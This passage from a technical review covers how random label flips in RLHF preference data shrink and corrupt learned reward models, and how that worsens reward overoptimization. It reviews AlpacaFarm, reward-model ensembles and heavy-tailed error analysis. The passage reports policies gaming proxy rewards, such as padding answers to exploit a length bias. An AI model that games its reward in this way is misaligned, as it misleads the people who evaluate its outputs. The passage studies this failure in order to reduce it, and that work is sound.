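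Their alternative is to show annotators some pairs a second time. An annotator who always repeats careful judgments gives the same label with probability 1/2 + η/2, whatever the rest of the population thinks. That is 90% for the first annotator above and 80% for the second. Liu and colleagues include a term for careful annotators who sometimes change their minds. The method can't detect someone who always picks the longer response, because that person's labels are perfectly consistent.

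### Noise rates estimated by models

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so no one can calculate an agreement rate for them. Some researchers use a model to estimate the noise instead. Their estimates range from about 1% to nearly 50%, and they don't all measure the same thing.

Huang and colleagues start from datasets with several labels per pair. They assume that each pair has a true label (A, B or a tie) and that each annotator has some probability of recording each label given the true one. Their algorithm alternates between inferring the true labels from the votes, with more weight on annotators who appear reliable, and re-estimating each annotator's reliability from the inferred labels. An annotator's score is the probability of recording the right label, averaged over the three possible true labels.

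The mean score was 0.646 for the 227 annotators of MultiPref and 0.617 for HelpSteer2, a similar dataset. An annotator who ignored the responses would score 0.333, and recording a tie when one response is slightly better lowers the score as much as choosing the worse one, so these scores don't mean that 35% to 38% of the labels favor the worse response. The algorithm also classified more pairs as ties than an equal-weight vote did. The share rose from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. In the test by Yan and colleagues, each group recorded ties on a similar share of pairs, roughly 30%.

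Like the conversion formula, the scores assume that annotators make mistakes independently, so a mistake shared by most annotators is treated as the truth. Some scores also rest on very little data, since most annotators who scored below 0.4 on MultiPref had labelled only a few pairs. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each label position in the record as one person, though the labels in that position may come from several people.

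*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* lists label noise estimates for five datasets, made with the software library Cleanlab. Cleanlab flags a label when it clearly contradicts the prediction of a classifier that didn't train on that example.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | people | 3.6% |
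| UltraFeedback | language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | people | 39.0% |
| SHP | people | 47.8% |

The paper that gives the 39% figure for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, defines its task on single responses, each with its own label, so the figure is not a flip rate for pairs. A 39% flip rate for pairs would imply that two annotators agree only 52% of the time, barely more than chance. If the errors were random, it would also mean that no reward model could match more than about 61% of held-out labels.

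The difference in format probably explains much of the spread. HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF include ratings of individual responses. HH-RLHF and SHP, which draws on Reddit replies, record only which of two responses people preferred. The natural way to label single responses from such a comparison is to mark the winner good and the loser bad, so when both are good, one still gets a bad label. A classifier that sees one response at a time would label both good, which contradicts the loser's label even though the annotator made no mistake. A share near 50%, like SHP's, is also roughly what one would expect if the classifier couldn't predict the labels at all.

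A low noise estimate from Cleanlab doesn't guarantee that the labels are accurate, because Cleanlab measures how predictable they are. UltraFeedback's ratings come from GPT-4, and a classifier can easily learn any bias that GPT-4 applies consistently, so the biased labels would look clean.

Liu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about three of the datasets with low noise estimates. They used preference models to estimate how clear-cut each comparison was and found that the preference was vague for most pairs in PKU, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. Both results can be right, because two responses can each have a reliable rating and still be almost equally good. Noise estimates for single responses are therefore a poor guide to how often annotators would disagree on pairs.

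Estimates of label noise based on a reward model's confidence can't easily distinguish wrong labels from pairs of similar responses. Shen and colleagues randomly flipped labels in four datasets and measured the probabilities that the trained reward models gave to the better response. These probabilities fell toward 50% faster with HH-RLHF and a dataset from the LMSYS chatbot arena than with the other two. The researchers suggest that HH-RLHF may have had more label noise before the flips. They also found that the two responses in its pairs are much more alike than those in UltraFeedback. A reward model should give probabilities near 50% for near-identical responses even if every label is right, so both explanations fit the result.

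## What random flips do to a learned reward

Random flips shrink a reward model's scores, however many labels there are, and make them less accurate when labels are limited. The shrinking usually preserves the ranking of responses, but the inaccuracy gives a policy more errors to exploit.

### With unlimited labels

Flips at a rate ε change the probability that a label favors response A from p to q = ε + (1 − 2ε)·p. A reward model with unlimited labels for a pair learns to predict q instead of p, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives

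learned gap = ln( q / (1 − q) )

The table applies this to labels that follow the Bradley–Terry formula before the flips.

| Gold gap | No flips | 10% flips | 25% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.42 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.05 | 1.05 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.19 | 1.10 |

The learned reward gap between two responses has the right sign at any flip rate ε below 50%. Small gaps are multiplied by 1 − 2ε, which is one half at 25% flips. Large gaps shrink more, because even a clearly better response wins at most a fraction 1 − ε of the labels. The learned gap therefore can't exceed ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is about 1.1 at 25% flips.

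The cap makes the most difference in experiments with deterministic labels, such as those of Gao and colleagues. With no flips, a larger gap always makes the recorded labels more probable, so the training loss keeps falling as the gap grows. With 25% flips, the best gap for every pair is ln 3, whether the winner is slightly better or far better. The model gives each response a single score, so it can't fit that gap for every pair among three responses and has to compromise. If A scores ln 3 above B and B scores ln 3 above C, then A scores 2 ln 3 above C.

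Random flips can make a reward model rank responses in the wrong order, even with unlimited labels. Suppose A is better than C by 5 points and B is better than C by 4. Annotators compare A directly with C, but they compare B only with D, a response halfway between B and C. They also compare D with C. Without flips, the model recovers the leads of 5 and 4. With 25% flips, the direct comparison gives A a lead of 1.08 over C, while the two 2-point steps shrink to 0.80 each and give B a lead of 1.60. The model therefore ranks B above A.

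Random flips don't change how a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses if the comparisons are balanced, meaning that every response meets every other equally often. The fit then ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win, and flips pull every win share toward 50% by the same factor. Aouad and colleagues use the same idea in a proof about sampling noise. They compare every pair within a set of responses once, rank the responses by win share, and show that the expected loss from choosing the top-ranked response tends to zero as the set grows.

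Real preference data are rarely this balanced. In the paper's own experiments, the 300 pairs for each prompt share no responses, so the reward model can relate two pairs only through what it has learned about the text. The model then preserves the ranking only if it is flexible enough to represent the shrunken gaps and the data cover different kinds of text evenly.

### The shrunken scale and the KL penalty

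Best-of-n sampling depends only on the order of the scores, so shrinking them makes no difference. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is different, because the penalty doesn't shrink along with the reward. For a penalty of strength β, the ideal optimized policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Halving every score r has exactly the same effect as doubling β.

Under a fixed KL penalty, label flips can greatly reduce how far the policy moves. If the scores of the initial policy's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the optimal policy under a penalty coefficient β is at a KL distance of s²/(2β²). With β = 0.25, that is 8 nats for s = 1 but only 2 nats for s = 0.5, and flipping 25% of labels would roughly halve the spread in this way. If gold reward peaks at around 5 nats with both reward models, the clean run ends past its peak and the noisy run ends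 before it. Comparing only the final policies could then make the noise look harmless or even useful, when its main effect was to limit how far the policy was optimized.

Gao and colleagues say that rescaling the reward probably makes no difference to their reinforcement learning, because their optimizer, Adam, is insensitive to the scale of the loss. But they set the KL penalty to zero in all the reinforcement-learning runs except those that tested the penalty. With a penalty, rescaling only the reward changes its weight relative to the penalty. Researchers who compare clean and noisy reward models with PPO therefore need to give the scores the same spread before training, or compare the policies at equal KL distance.

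### With a limited number of labels

If 25 of 100 labels are flipped, they cancel 25 of the correct ones. This leaves the signal of 50 labels with the random scatter of 100. Because scatter relative to the signal shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, making up for the halved signal takes four times as many labels.

Suppose a reward model must learn which features of a response people value, and for each feature it sees 100 pairs in which only one response has it. One useful feature wins 70% of careful comparisons, while 1,000 worthless features win 50% on average. Flipping 25% of the labels at random lowers the useful feature's expected share from 70% to 60% and leaves the worthless ones at 50%. By chance, a worthless feature wins 60 or more of its 100 comparisons about 2.8% of the time, and 70 or more about 0.004% of the time. So with flips, about 28 worthless features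 look at least as good as the useful one, while without flips there would almost certainly be none. The worthless features' results vary by chance as much as before, but the useful feature's advantage is smaller, so more of them match it.

The *effective sample size* of N noisy labels is the number of clean labels that would carry the same information, roughly N·(1 − 2ε)².

| Flip rate | Largest learned gap | Shrinkage of small gaps (1 − 2ε) | Noisy labels per clean label |
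|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.94 | 0.90 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| 17% | 1.59 | 0.66 | 2.3 |
| 25% | 1.10 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 35% | 0.62 | 0.30 | 11 |
| 45% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 100 |

The 17% row matches the flip rate implied by labellers' agreement in the summarization project. That rate includes sampling noise, so the factor due to human mistakes is probably less than 2.3 in that project.

The formula comes from the Fisher information, which measures how precisely a label pins down the score gap. Dividing the information in a flipped label by that in a clean one gives

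(1 − 2ε)² · p(1 − p) / ( q(1 − q) )

For two equally good responses, p and q are both 50% and the ratio is exactly (1 − 2ε)². The ratio shrinks as the gap between the responses grows. At 25% flips, a noisy label carries a quarter of the information of a clean one when the gap is 0, an eighth when the gap is 2, and about a fortieth when the gap is 4. The effective sample size is therefore a good approximation for close pairs but too high for obvious ones.

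The factor of 4 works least well when the clean labels would be deterministic. One clean label then settles which response is better, but with 25% flips, it takes nine labels for a majority vote to be right 95% of the time. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 deterministic labels barely beat chance. If the factor of 4 applied, 25% flips would raise that threshold to about 8,000, but the real increase could be larger.

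Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, reach the same factor from a different starting point. They flip labels deliberately, so that nobody can tell what an individual annotator chose. Their reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and they estimate the weights from n labels with an estimator that knows the flip rate. Its error is proportional to

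1/(1 − 2ε) · √(d/n)

The squared error is therefore the same as with n·(1 − 2ε)² clean labels. They also prove a lower bound showing that no estimator can do much better if the possible score gaps are modest. Their guarantee weakens exponentially as the largest possible gap grows, which fits with the approximation being poor for obvious pairs. They tested the theory only on simulated data with 3 to 10 features, whereas a large reward model learns its own features and has billions of weights.

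Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs. They assume that there are two kinds of prompt, each with its own correct answer, that the model's internal representations of each kind cluster around a separate direction, and that training stops after a limited number of steps. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the model's error rate on new pairs stays close to zero until the flip rate ε comes within about √(log N / N) of 50%, where N is the number of training pairs, up to a constant that depends on how tight the clusters are. For looser clusters, the number of labels needed for low error grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)².

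Im and Li flipped 0% to 50% of the labels in two datasets about personality traits. Accuracy held up to higher flip rates in the dataset where the representations of the two answers were much further apart (a distance of 18.3 against 5.1 for the same 8B model). This helps explain why some preference datasets tolerate many wrong labels. But Im and Li measured how often a model picks the right answer, and they didn't optimize a policy against a learned reward and track its gold reward.

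### Memorized labels

All of this assumes that the reward model averages over many labels, but a large network can memorize individual labels instead. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so the network can fit a flipped label by scoring the worse response higher, with no other label for that pair to offset the error.

The training loss can reveal whether a reward model has memorized flipped labels. If the clean labels are deterministic and 25% are flipped, a model that can't tell which labels are wrong does best by scoring the correct response ln 3 above the other on every pair, for an average loss of 0.56. A training loss well below 0.56 means that the model has memorized some of the flips. The gaps between its scores can then exceed ln 3, and it ranks the memorized pairs in the wrong order.

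*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* proves that ordinary training on noisy labels fits the noise as well as the true preferences, because the expected loss splits into a part from each. The paper adds that wrong labels dominate the updates for examples with a high error rate. Uniform flips below 50% don't dominate on average, since most pairs of any given kind still have the right label. However, a pair whose only label is wrong pushes the model the wrong way on every pass through the data.

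The harm that memorizing flipped labels does to the scores of new responses depends on how the network memorizes them. If it relies on details found only in one pair, the scores of other responses hardly change. If it relies on features that many responses share, the error spreads. Training for fewer passes gives the network less opportunity to memorize in either way. Aouad and colleagues train for a single pass, and Im and Li's guarantee covers only training that stops while the loss is still a sizable fraction of its initial value. Gao and colleagues found that four passes over the same 2,000 labels gave no better gold reward than one, while one pass over 8,000 labels gave much better results. Their labels had no flips, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage repeated passes do when labels are wrong.

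### Selecting on noise

Gao and colleagues use a simple model to connect errors in the proxy to the outcome of optimization. The proxy reward equals the gold reward plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions centered on zero. If the gold reward has variance 1 and the error has variance v, then

average gold reward at proxy reward c = c / (1 + v)

Out of every point of proxy reward, 1/(1 + v) is real and the rest is luck.

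The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The proxy has a standard deviation of √(1 + v), so best-of-1,000 sampling chooses a response with an average proxy reward of 3.24·√(1 + v) and an average gold reward of 3.24/√(1 + v).

| Error variance | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Proxy–gold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 0 |
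| 0.25 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 4 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 5.80 |

Error variance is inversely proportional to the effective sample size, so flipping 25% of the labels quadruples the variance if all of the error comes from having too few labels. In the table, this is the step from 0.25 to 1, where gold reward falls from about 2.9 to 2.3 and the gap widens from about 0.7 to 2.3.

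Dividing the proxy by 1 + v would make it the best available prediction of the gold reward and remove the gap, but the loss of gold reward would remain.

The model probably overstates the loss for large datasets. Aouad and colleagues found that the highest gold reward a policy reaches grows roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of labels. Going from 300,000 labels to 75,000 lowers √(log M) by 6%, compared with the 21% drop in the table. Under their theory, a policy should stop at a KL distance of about log M plus a constant, so with a quarter as many effective labels it would stop about ln 4, or 1.4 nats, earlier. They tested sampling noise, not uniform flips, so the 6% and 1.4-nat figures are extrapolations.

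### Why independent errors don't make gold reward fall

In the model above, more optimization always helps, because a higher proxy reward is always evidence, however weak, of a higher gold reward. With an error variance of 1, best-of-10 sampling gives a gold reward of 1.1, best-of-100 gives 1.8, best-of-1,000 gives 2.3 and best-of-10,000 gives 2.7. Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall they observed must have another cause, and they mainly blame responses unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model could learn to favor length, and the policy would then produce answers far past the point where extra length improves them.

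Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out which kinds of error allow gold reward to fall. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error and study the error's *tail*, or how quickly larger errors become rarer. A tail is *heavy* if it shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential curve, and *light* otherwise, as in the normal distribution.

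Suppose the error in the proxy reward is independent of the gold reward. If the error has a heavy tail and the gold reward has a much lighter one, the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from extreme errors, so the average gold reward of responses above a proxy threshold eventually returns to that of an unoptimized policy as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough, as with a normal distribution, the average gold reward keeps rising without limit, provided that arbitrarily good responses exist.

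Kwa and colleagues prove, without assuming independence, that heavy tails also make the KL penalty ineffective. If the probability of a proxy reward above t is 1/t³, a policy that scores above 1,000 on 1% of its responses gains at least 10 points of average proxy reward at a KL distance of about 0.15 nats. Scoring above 100,000 on one response in 10,000 gives the same gain at 0.0025 nats. With normally distributed scores of variance 1, putting 1% of the probability on responses above 1,000 would require a KL distance of about 5,000 nats.

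Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of more than 13 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. Random flips probably don't make the tails heavier, because they limit the score gaps on pairs like those in the training data.

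The remaining possibility is that error and gold reward are dependent, which is how Kwa and colleagues explain the peak that Gao and colleagues observed. They point out that such a peak can occur even if the errors average zero at every level of quality. To take an invented example, suppose 99% of responses have a normally distributed gold reward with variance 1, and the reward model scores them perfectly. The other 1% are of an unusual type that appears in few training pairs. They all have a gold reward of 0, and the model's errors on them are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1.5. If those errors come from a shortage of labels, flipping 25% of the labels doubles the standard deviation to 3. The table gives the average gold reward of the responses with the highest proxy reward.

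| Share of responses kept | KL distance (nats) | Error 1.5 (no flips) | Error 3 (25% flips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| top 10% | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| top 1% | 4.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| top 0.3% | 5.8 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| top 0.1% | 6.9 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| top 0.01% | 9.2 | 2.1 | 0.0 |

Gold reward peaks and then falls with both clean and flipped labels, because the highest scores eventually go to unusual responses that the reward model happens to overrate. With flips, the peak is lower and earlier, and the fall is much steeper. The flips make an existing weakness much easier to reach.

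The example is exaggerated in some respects. A real reward model makes similar errors on similar responses, so it might undervalue the whole unusual type, and a policy would then avoid that type. Some of the error would also come from the model's limits rather than from scarce labels, and flips wouldn't increase that part. Experiments that add flips under a known gold reward are needed to measure how closely real reward models resemble the right-hand column.

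## Experiments that inject label noise under a known gold reward

The first clear evidence that random label flips worsen overoptimization came from AlpacaFarm, a simulator that Dubois and colleagues built in 2023. They controlled the simulated annotators, so they could train reward models on preferences with and without flips, then have the annotators judge the optimized answers without flips.

### The AlpacaFarm experiments

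Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 example answers. The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each of 10,000 further instructions, and one of 13 simulated annotators chose between them. Five annotators ran on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. To flip 25% of the labels, the researchers replaced half of them with coin tosses. They then trained a reward model on the pairs and optimized against it with best-of-n sampling, PPO and expert iteration, which fine-tunes the model on its own best-of-n answers.

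They scored each policy by its win rate, the share of 805 test instructions on which the judges preferred its answer to Davinci003's. The judges were the same 13 annotators without label flips, so they served as the gold reward. Win rate and proxy reward are on different scales, so these experiments can show where quality peaks and how far it falls, but not the gap between proxy and gold reward.

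The researchers compared three sources of labels. With labels from human crowdworkers, win rates rose and then fell as the proxy reward increased. The noisy simulator produced the same pattern. PPO typically performed best after 40 to 80 of its 390 steps, and best-of-n performed best at about n = 16. With labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, win rates did not fall, and best-of-1,024 sampling looked much better than PPO, although PPO was better with human labels.

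Unlike the single GPT-4 prompt, the simulator uses a varied pool of annotators and flips some of the labels. To separate the two effects, Dubois and colleagues trained reward models on all four combinations and ran best-of-n sampling against each. Without flips, win rates kept rising with n, whether the labels came from the pool or from GPT-4 alone. With flips, overoptimization was strongest for the pool and seemed to occur for GPT-4 alone too. Disagreement among the 13 annotators didn't cause overoptimization by itself in this test, but it appears to have strengthened the effect of the flips.

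They also tried four flip rates: 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%. (The text gives the second as 0.17%, evidently a misprint of the 17.5% in the figure caption.) Win rates kept rising at 0% and 17.5%, but rose and then fell at 25% and 35%. Overoptimization grew roughly in step with the flip rate.

Dubois and colleagues set the simulator to flip 25% of labels because that was the lowest rate they tried that produced overoptimization. This choice partly explains why the simulator matches the peak in the human data, so the match doesn't show that people flip a quarter of their labels.

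### Is the simulator as noisy as people?

Dubois and colleagues also measured how often one label from a source differed from the majority of three labels from the same source. The rate was 10% for the single GPT-4 prompt, 26% for the pool without flips, 35% for people and 43% for the pool with 25% flips. They describe the simulator's variability as close to that of people, but it is clearly noisier.

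The third column below gives the error rate for a single label, calculated from these rates with the majority-vote formula used earlier for human annotators. An error here is any departure from the source's usual choice. Three rows have no measured disagreement, so their error rates come from adding the flips to the source's own errors.

| Labels | Disagreement with majority | Implied error rate | Best-of-n win rate |
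|---|---|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 10% | 8% | keeps rising |
| Pool of 13 | 26% | 20% | keeps rising |
| People | 35% | 27% | turns down |
| GPT-4 prompt, 25% flips | – | 29% | seems to turn down |
| Pool, 17.5% flips | – | 30% | keeps rising |
| Pool, 25% flips | 43% | 35% | turns down |
| Pool, 35% flips | – | 41% | turns down |

The arithmetic holds for the pool with 25% flips. Its measured disagreement implies an error rate of 35%, which is also the rate expected from flipping 25% of the labels when 20% were already wrong.

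By this calculation, about 12% flips would have made the pool as noisy as people. At 17.5%, the pool was slightly noisier than people but produced no visible peak, whereas the human labels did produce one. This comparison assumes that the researchers varied the flip rate on the pool, as the simulator's design suggests. The peak at 17.5% may have come too late or been too shallow to see, or human labels may have some fault besides random noise, such as a bias that annotators share. The row for GPT-4 with flips slightly favors the first explanation, because it seemed to turn down at about the same total error rate.

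The size of the fall is also uncertain. For policies trained on human labels and judged by people, Dubois and colleagues list 51% for best-of-16 in one table and 50.7% for best-of-1,024 in another. If both entries are right, raising n from 16 to 1,024 lowered the result by only about 0.3 percentage points, so "overoptimization" here is closer to a plateau than to a large drop.

### Which labels gave the best policy

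People also judged policies trained on different labels. PPO won 55% of comparisons with Davinci003 when trained on human labels, 50% when trained on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt and 43% when trained on labels from the noisy simulator. The starting model, before PPO, won 44%. The standard errors in the main human evaluation are about 1.7 points, so the 7-point difference between GPT-4 and the simulator is probably real, and PPO on the noisy labels appears not to have improved the starting model. Dubois and colleagues describe a trade-off in which simulators that imitate people more faithfully train worse models.

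The 7-point gap may not be due to flips alone, because the two sets of labels also came from different annotators. The researchers didn't have human judges evaluate a policy trained on the clean pool, but their simulated evaluation suggests that flips aren't the only cause. In that evaluation, PPO on noisy labels raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%, but the gain disappeared when people judged what is apparently the same policy. The reward model had learned the simulated pool's preferences despite the noise.

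The simulated annotators' preferences do differ from people's. Without flips, the majority of four simulated annotators disagreed with the majority of four people on 38% of pairs. If both groups had the same underlying preferences and made only random mistakes, at the rates in the table above, the majorities would disagree on about 24%. The single GPT-4 prompt did slightly better, at 33%. Studies of flips in AlpacaFarm therefore need to keep the judge fixed, as the best-of-n ablation does, and their win rates can't be assumed to carry over to people.

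### Ensembles of reward models under noise

Coste and colleagues added label flips to the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. Their gold model was the 7B reward model that the AlpacaFarm team had trained on human preferences, so their study isn't independent of AlpacaFarm. The policy, a 1.4B model from the open Pythia family, wrote two responses to each of 46,000 prompts. The gold model labelled the pairs, and the researchers made a second copy of the data with 25% of the labels reversed. They trained proxy reward models of 7M, 44M and 1.3B parameters for five passes over the data, then optimized against them using best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500 and PPO for 3,000 steps.

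Coste and colleagues give two reasons for flipping 25% of the labels. The first is that human annotators often disagree about 25% of the time, though by the earlier conversion that much disagreement implies only about 15% flips. The second, given in an appendix, is that they found overoptimization hard to observe within their limit on n, and the flips made it visible.

Some overoptimization occurred even without label flips. Five 44M reward models were trained on the same clean labels, with only the random seed changed, which sets the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. Some of the five overoptimized, while at least one didn't.

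The main subject of the study is a remedy. An *ensemble* is a set of reward models, here five that differ only in their seeds, whose scores the developer combines into one reward. If r₁ to r_k are the scores of one response, Coste and colleagues compare

mean: R = average of the rᵢ

worst case: R = lowest of the rᵢ

variance-penalized: R = average of the rᵢ − λ · (variance of the rᵢ)

where λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against a response. The invented scores below show how the three rules differ, with λ = 0.5.

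| Response | Scores from five models | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| B | 3.0, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Four of the five models score A above B, but one badly overrates B. The mean rule picks B, so a policy can still exploit a single faulty model if its error is large enough. The two conservative rules pick A, but they also pass over good responses on which the models' scores disagree.

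#### Best-of-n results

Without flipped labels, all three ensembles avoided overoptimization and raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% over the average single reward model. With 25% of labels flipped, the gain was up to about 75%, though the paper's abstract says 70%. The worst-case and variance-penalized ensembles still showed no fall in gold reward at n = 12,500, but the mean ensemble overoptimized.

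The increase from 30% to 75% could come mostly from a smaller baseline, so it doesn't mean that ensembles help more than twice as much with noisy labels. Suppose a single model reaches a gold reward of 1.0 with clean labels and 0.5 with noisy ones. A 30% gain on the first is 0.30, and a 75% gain on the second is 0.375, which is 25% larger.

The paper's win rates support this reading. At n = 12,500, the variance-penalized ensemble of 44M models beat single models on 57.2% of prompts without label flips and 58.2% with them, with standard deviations of about 1 point. By this measure, the flips did not clearly change the ensemble's advantage. They presumably lowered the gold reward of both the single models and the ensemble.

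The mean ensemble overoptimized under noise, but its failure looks mild by the same measure. At the end of the curve, it still beat single models on 57.8% of prompts, compared with 58.2% and 58.3% for the conservative ensembles. The difference was clearer with small 7M proxies, where the mean ensemble won on 57.7% of prompts and the variance-penalized ensemble on 61.3%.

#### PPO results and the KL penalty

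PPO moved the policy much further than best-of-n sampling did. Coste and colleagues cut off their PPO plots at a KL distance of 150, but that number isn't comparable with the best-of-n scale. They estimate the distance as half the average square of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), because the usual estimate, the plain average, varies a lot and can be negative. An average of squares is never less than the square of the average, so if the ratio covers a whole response, a reading of 150 corresponds to a true KL distance of at most √300, or about 17 nats.

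With no KL penalty, the conservative ensembles reduced overoptimization in PPO but didn't remove it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 removed it with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a penalty of 0.2 to remove overoptimization, and the final gold reward was then much lower. Its best final gold reward came at 0.01, where it still overoptimized. A run whose gold reward peaks and then falls can finish above one held back from the start, so the fall alone is a poor measure of how well training went.

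The mean ensemble allows a more direct comparison of clean and noisy labels. It did best with a penalty of 0.01 when the labels were clean and 0.1 when 25% were flipped. Flips shrink the reward model's scores, so the same penalty should restrain a noisy proxy more than a clean one, unless the researchers rescaled the scores. The noisy ensemble still did best with a penalty ten times as strong, which suggests that its high scores were much less reliable.

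The spread of scores within the ensemble gives similar evidence. Without flips, the five models agreed closely at the start of PPO, and the variance of their scores almost tripled as the policy optimized their mean. With 25% flips, the variance started much higher and grew about 2.5 times. Under the variance-penalized rule, with λ = 0.1, it grew by only about 20%. This fits the account in the previous section, in which flips enlarge the reward model's errors and optimization pushes the policy toward the responses where those errors are largest.

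Conservative ensembles kept their advantage with 35% of the labels flipped, and with 25% flipped in a run extended to 10,000 PPO steps. Coste and colleagues also varied the dataset size at 25% noise and found that ensembles helped at every size.

#### What an ensemble can't catch

The researchers trained all five models in an ensemble on the full dataset because training on less data led to worse models. All five therefore learned from the same wrong labels. Errors that come from the seed differ between models, so the ensemble can average them out or detect them as disagreement. An error that all five models learned from the same flipped label won't show up as disagreement. Random flips scattered over 46,000 prompts probably leave few of these shared errors on new responses, but a bias that affects thousands of labels in the same direction would leave many.

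The results for the largest proxies suggest that much of the damage depends on the seed. In best-of-n sampling with 25% of labels flipped, the mean ensemble of 1.3B reward models beat single models on 72.3% of prompts, and the variance-penalized ensemble did so on 73.8%. Both rates were about 58% for the 44M models. Averaging alone gave nearly all of the benefit, so the errors of the 1.3B models must have been largely independent of each other. One possible reason is that a larger network can memorize more flipped labels in five training passes, and each copy memorizes them differently. The paper reports no clean-label win rates for models of this size, so the flips may not be responsible.

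The failures also showed a systematic bias. When Coste and colleagues asked a policy trained with PPO against a single reward model for the closest airport to Seattle, it named the right one and then kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. They conclude that the reward model had come to favor long answers regardless of content. Random label flips are symmetric, so they don't create a preference for length, but they can weaken the evidence that would have corrected it, whether the preference came from the labels or from the network.

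### Later tests with flips and optimization

Later papers that flip preference labels mostly do so to compare remedies. They tend to report how several methods perform at one or two noise levels and give less detail on how noise changes the course of optimization.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) comes closest to the design of Coste and colleagues. It tests a penalty meant to keep the policy among responses like those the reward model saw in training. One experiment added 15% label noise to the training data of 1.1B proxy reward models. Every algorithm tested reached a lower gold reward than with clean labels, though the new method still did better than the others. The noise rate is below the 17.5% at which AlpacaFarm showed no peak. Noise can thus reduce policy quality well before it produces an obvious peak, and someone who looks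 only for a peak would miss the loss.

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) covers more varied data. It flips 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, the Reddit summaries and UltraFeedback. It then trains reward models with several loss functions and compares the results by win rate against the supervised model, which gives one end point for each method and flip rate. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) flips labels at random and trains the policy directly on the pairs, with no separate reward model. It scores the policy on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks judged by a language model. Neither design can locate a peak, because that takes several measurements along the same run.

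Aouad and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, though they used sampling noise instead of uniform flips. For each proxy size, the clean and noisy runs shared the same starting weights, comparison order and test responses, so only the labels differed. They recorded the highest gold reward along a best-of-n curve that reached n = 8,192, a KL divergence of about 8 nats. They also tested an idealized form of KL-penalized reinforcement learning that reweights the sampled responses by their proxy reward.

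With noisy labels, the peak gold reward still grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of labels. The curve explained 95% to 96% of the variation for the noisy runs of the 0.6B and 1.7B proxies, against about 99% for the clean ones. Aouad and colleagues suggest that noise needs more labels before it averages out. These percentages describe only the shape of the trend, so a noisy proxy could follow the same growth pattern while earning much less gold reward at every M. "Robust to noise" here means that the peak reward still grows roughly with √(log M).

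With the 0.6B proxy and noisy labels, a curve in log M fitted slightly better than one in √(log M), but the difference was too small to choose between them. The analysis also uses only the peak of each gold reward curve, so it doesn't measure how far the reward fell afterwards.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, flip 10% to 40% of the labels and measure how accurately a new kind of reward model ranks responses. Their PPO experiments use a reward model trained on a different, higher-quality dataset. Because the study measures accuracy under noise and the quality of the optimized policy in separate experiments, the table below omits it.

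| Test | Noise | What was optimized | Judge | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | 17.5%, 25%, 35% flips | best-of-n against 7B proxies | simulated pool without flips | win rate turns down at 25% and above |
| Coste and colleagues | 25%, 35% flips | best-of-n and PPO against proxies of 7M to 1.3B | 7B gold model | conservative ensembles beat single models; mean ensemble overoptimizes at 25% |
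| *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* | 15% | reinforcement learning against 1.1B proxies | gold model | lower gold reward for every algorithm |
| *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* | 20%, 40% flips | policies from several reward-model losses | win rate against the supervised model | one end point per method |
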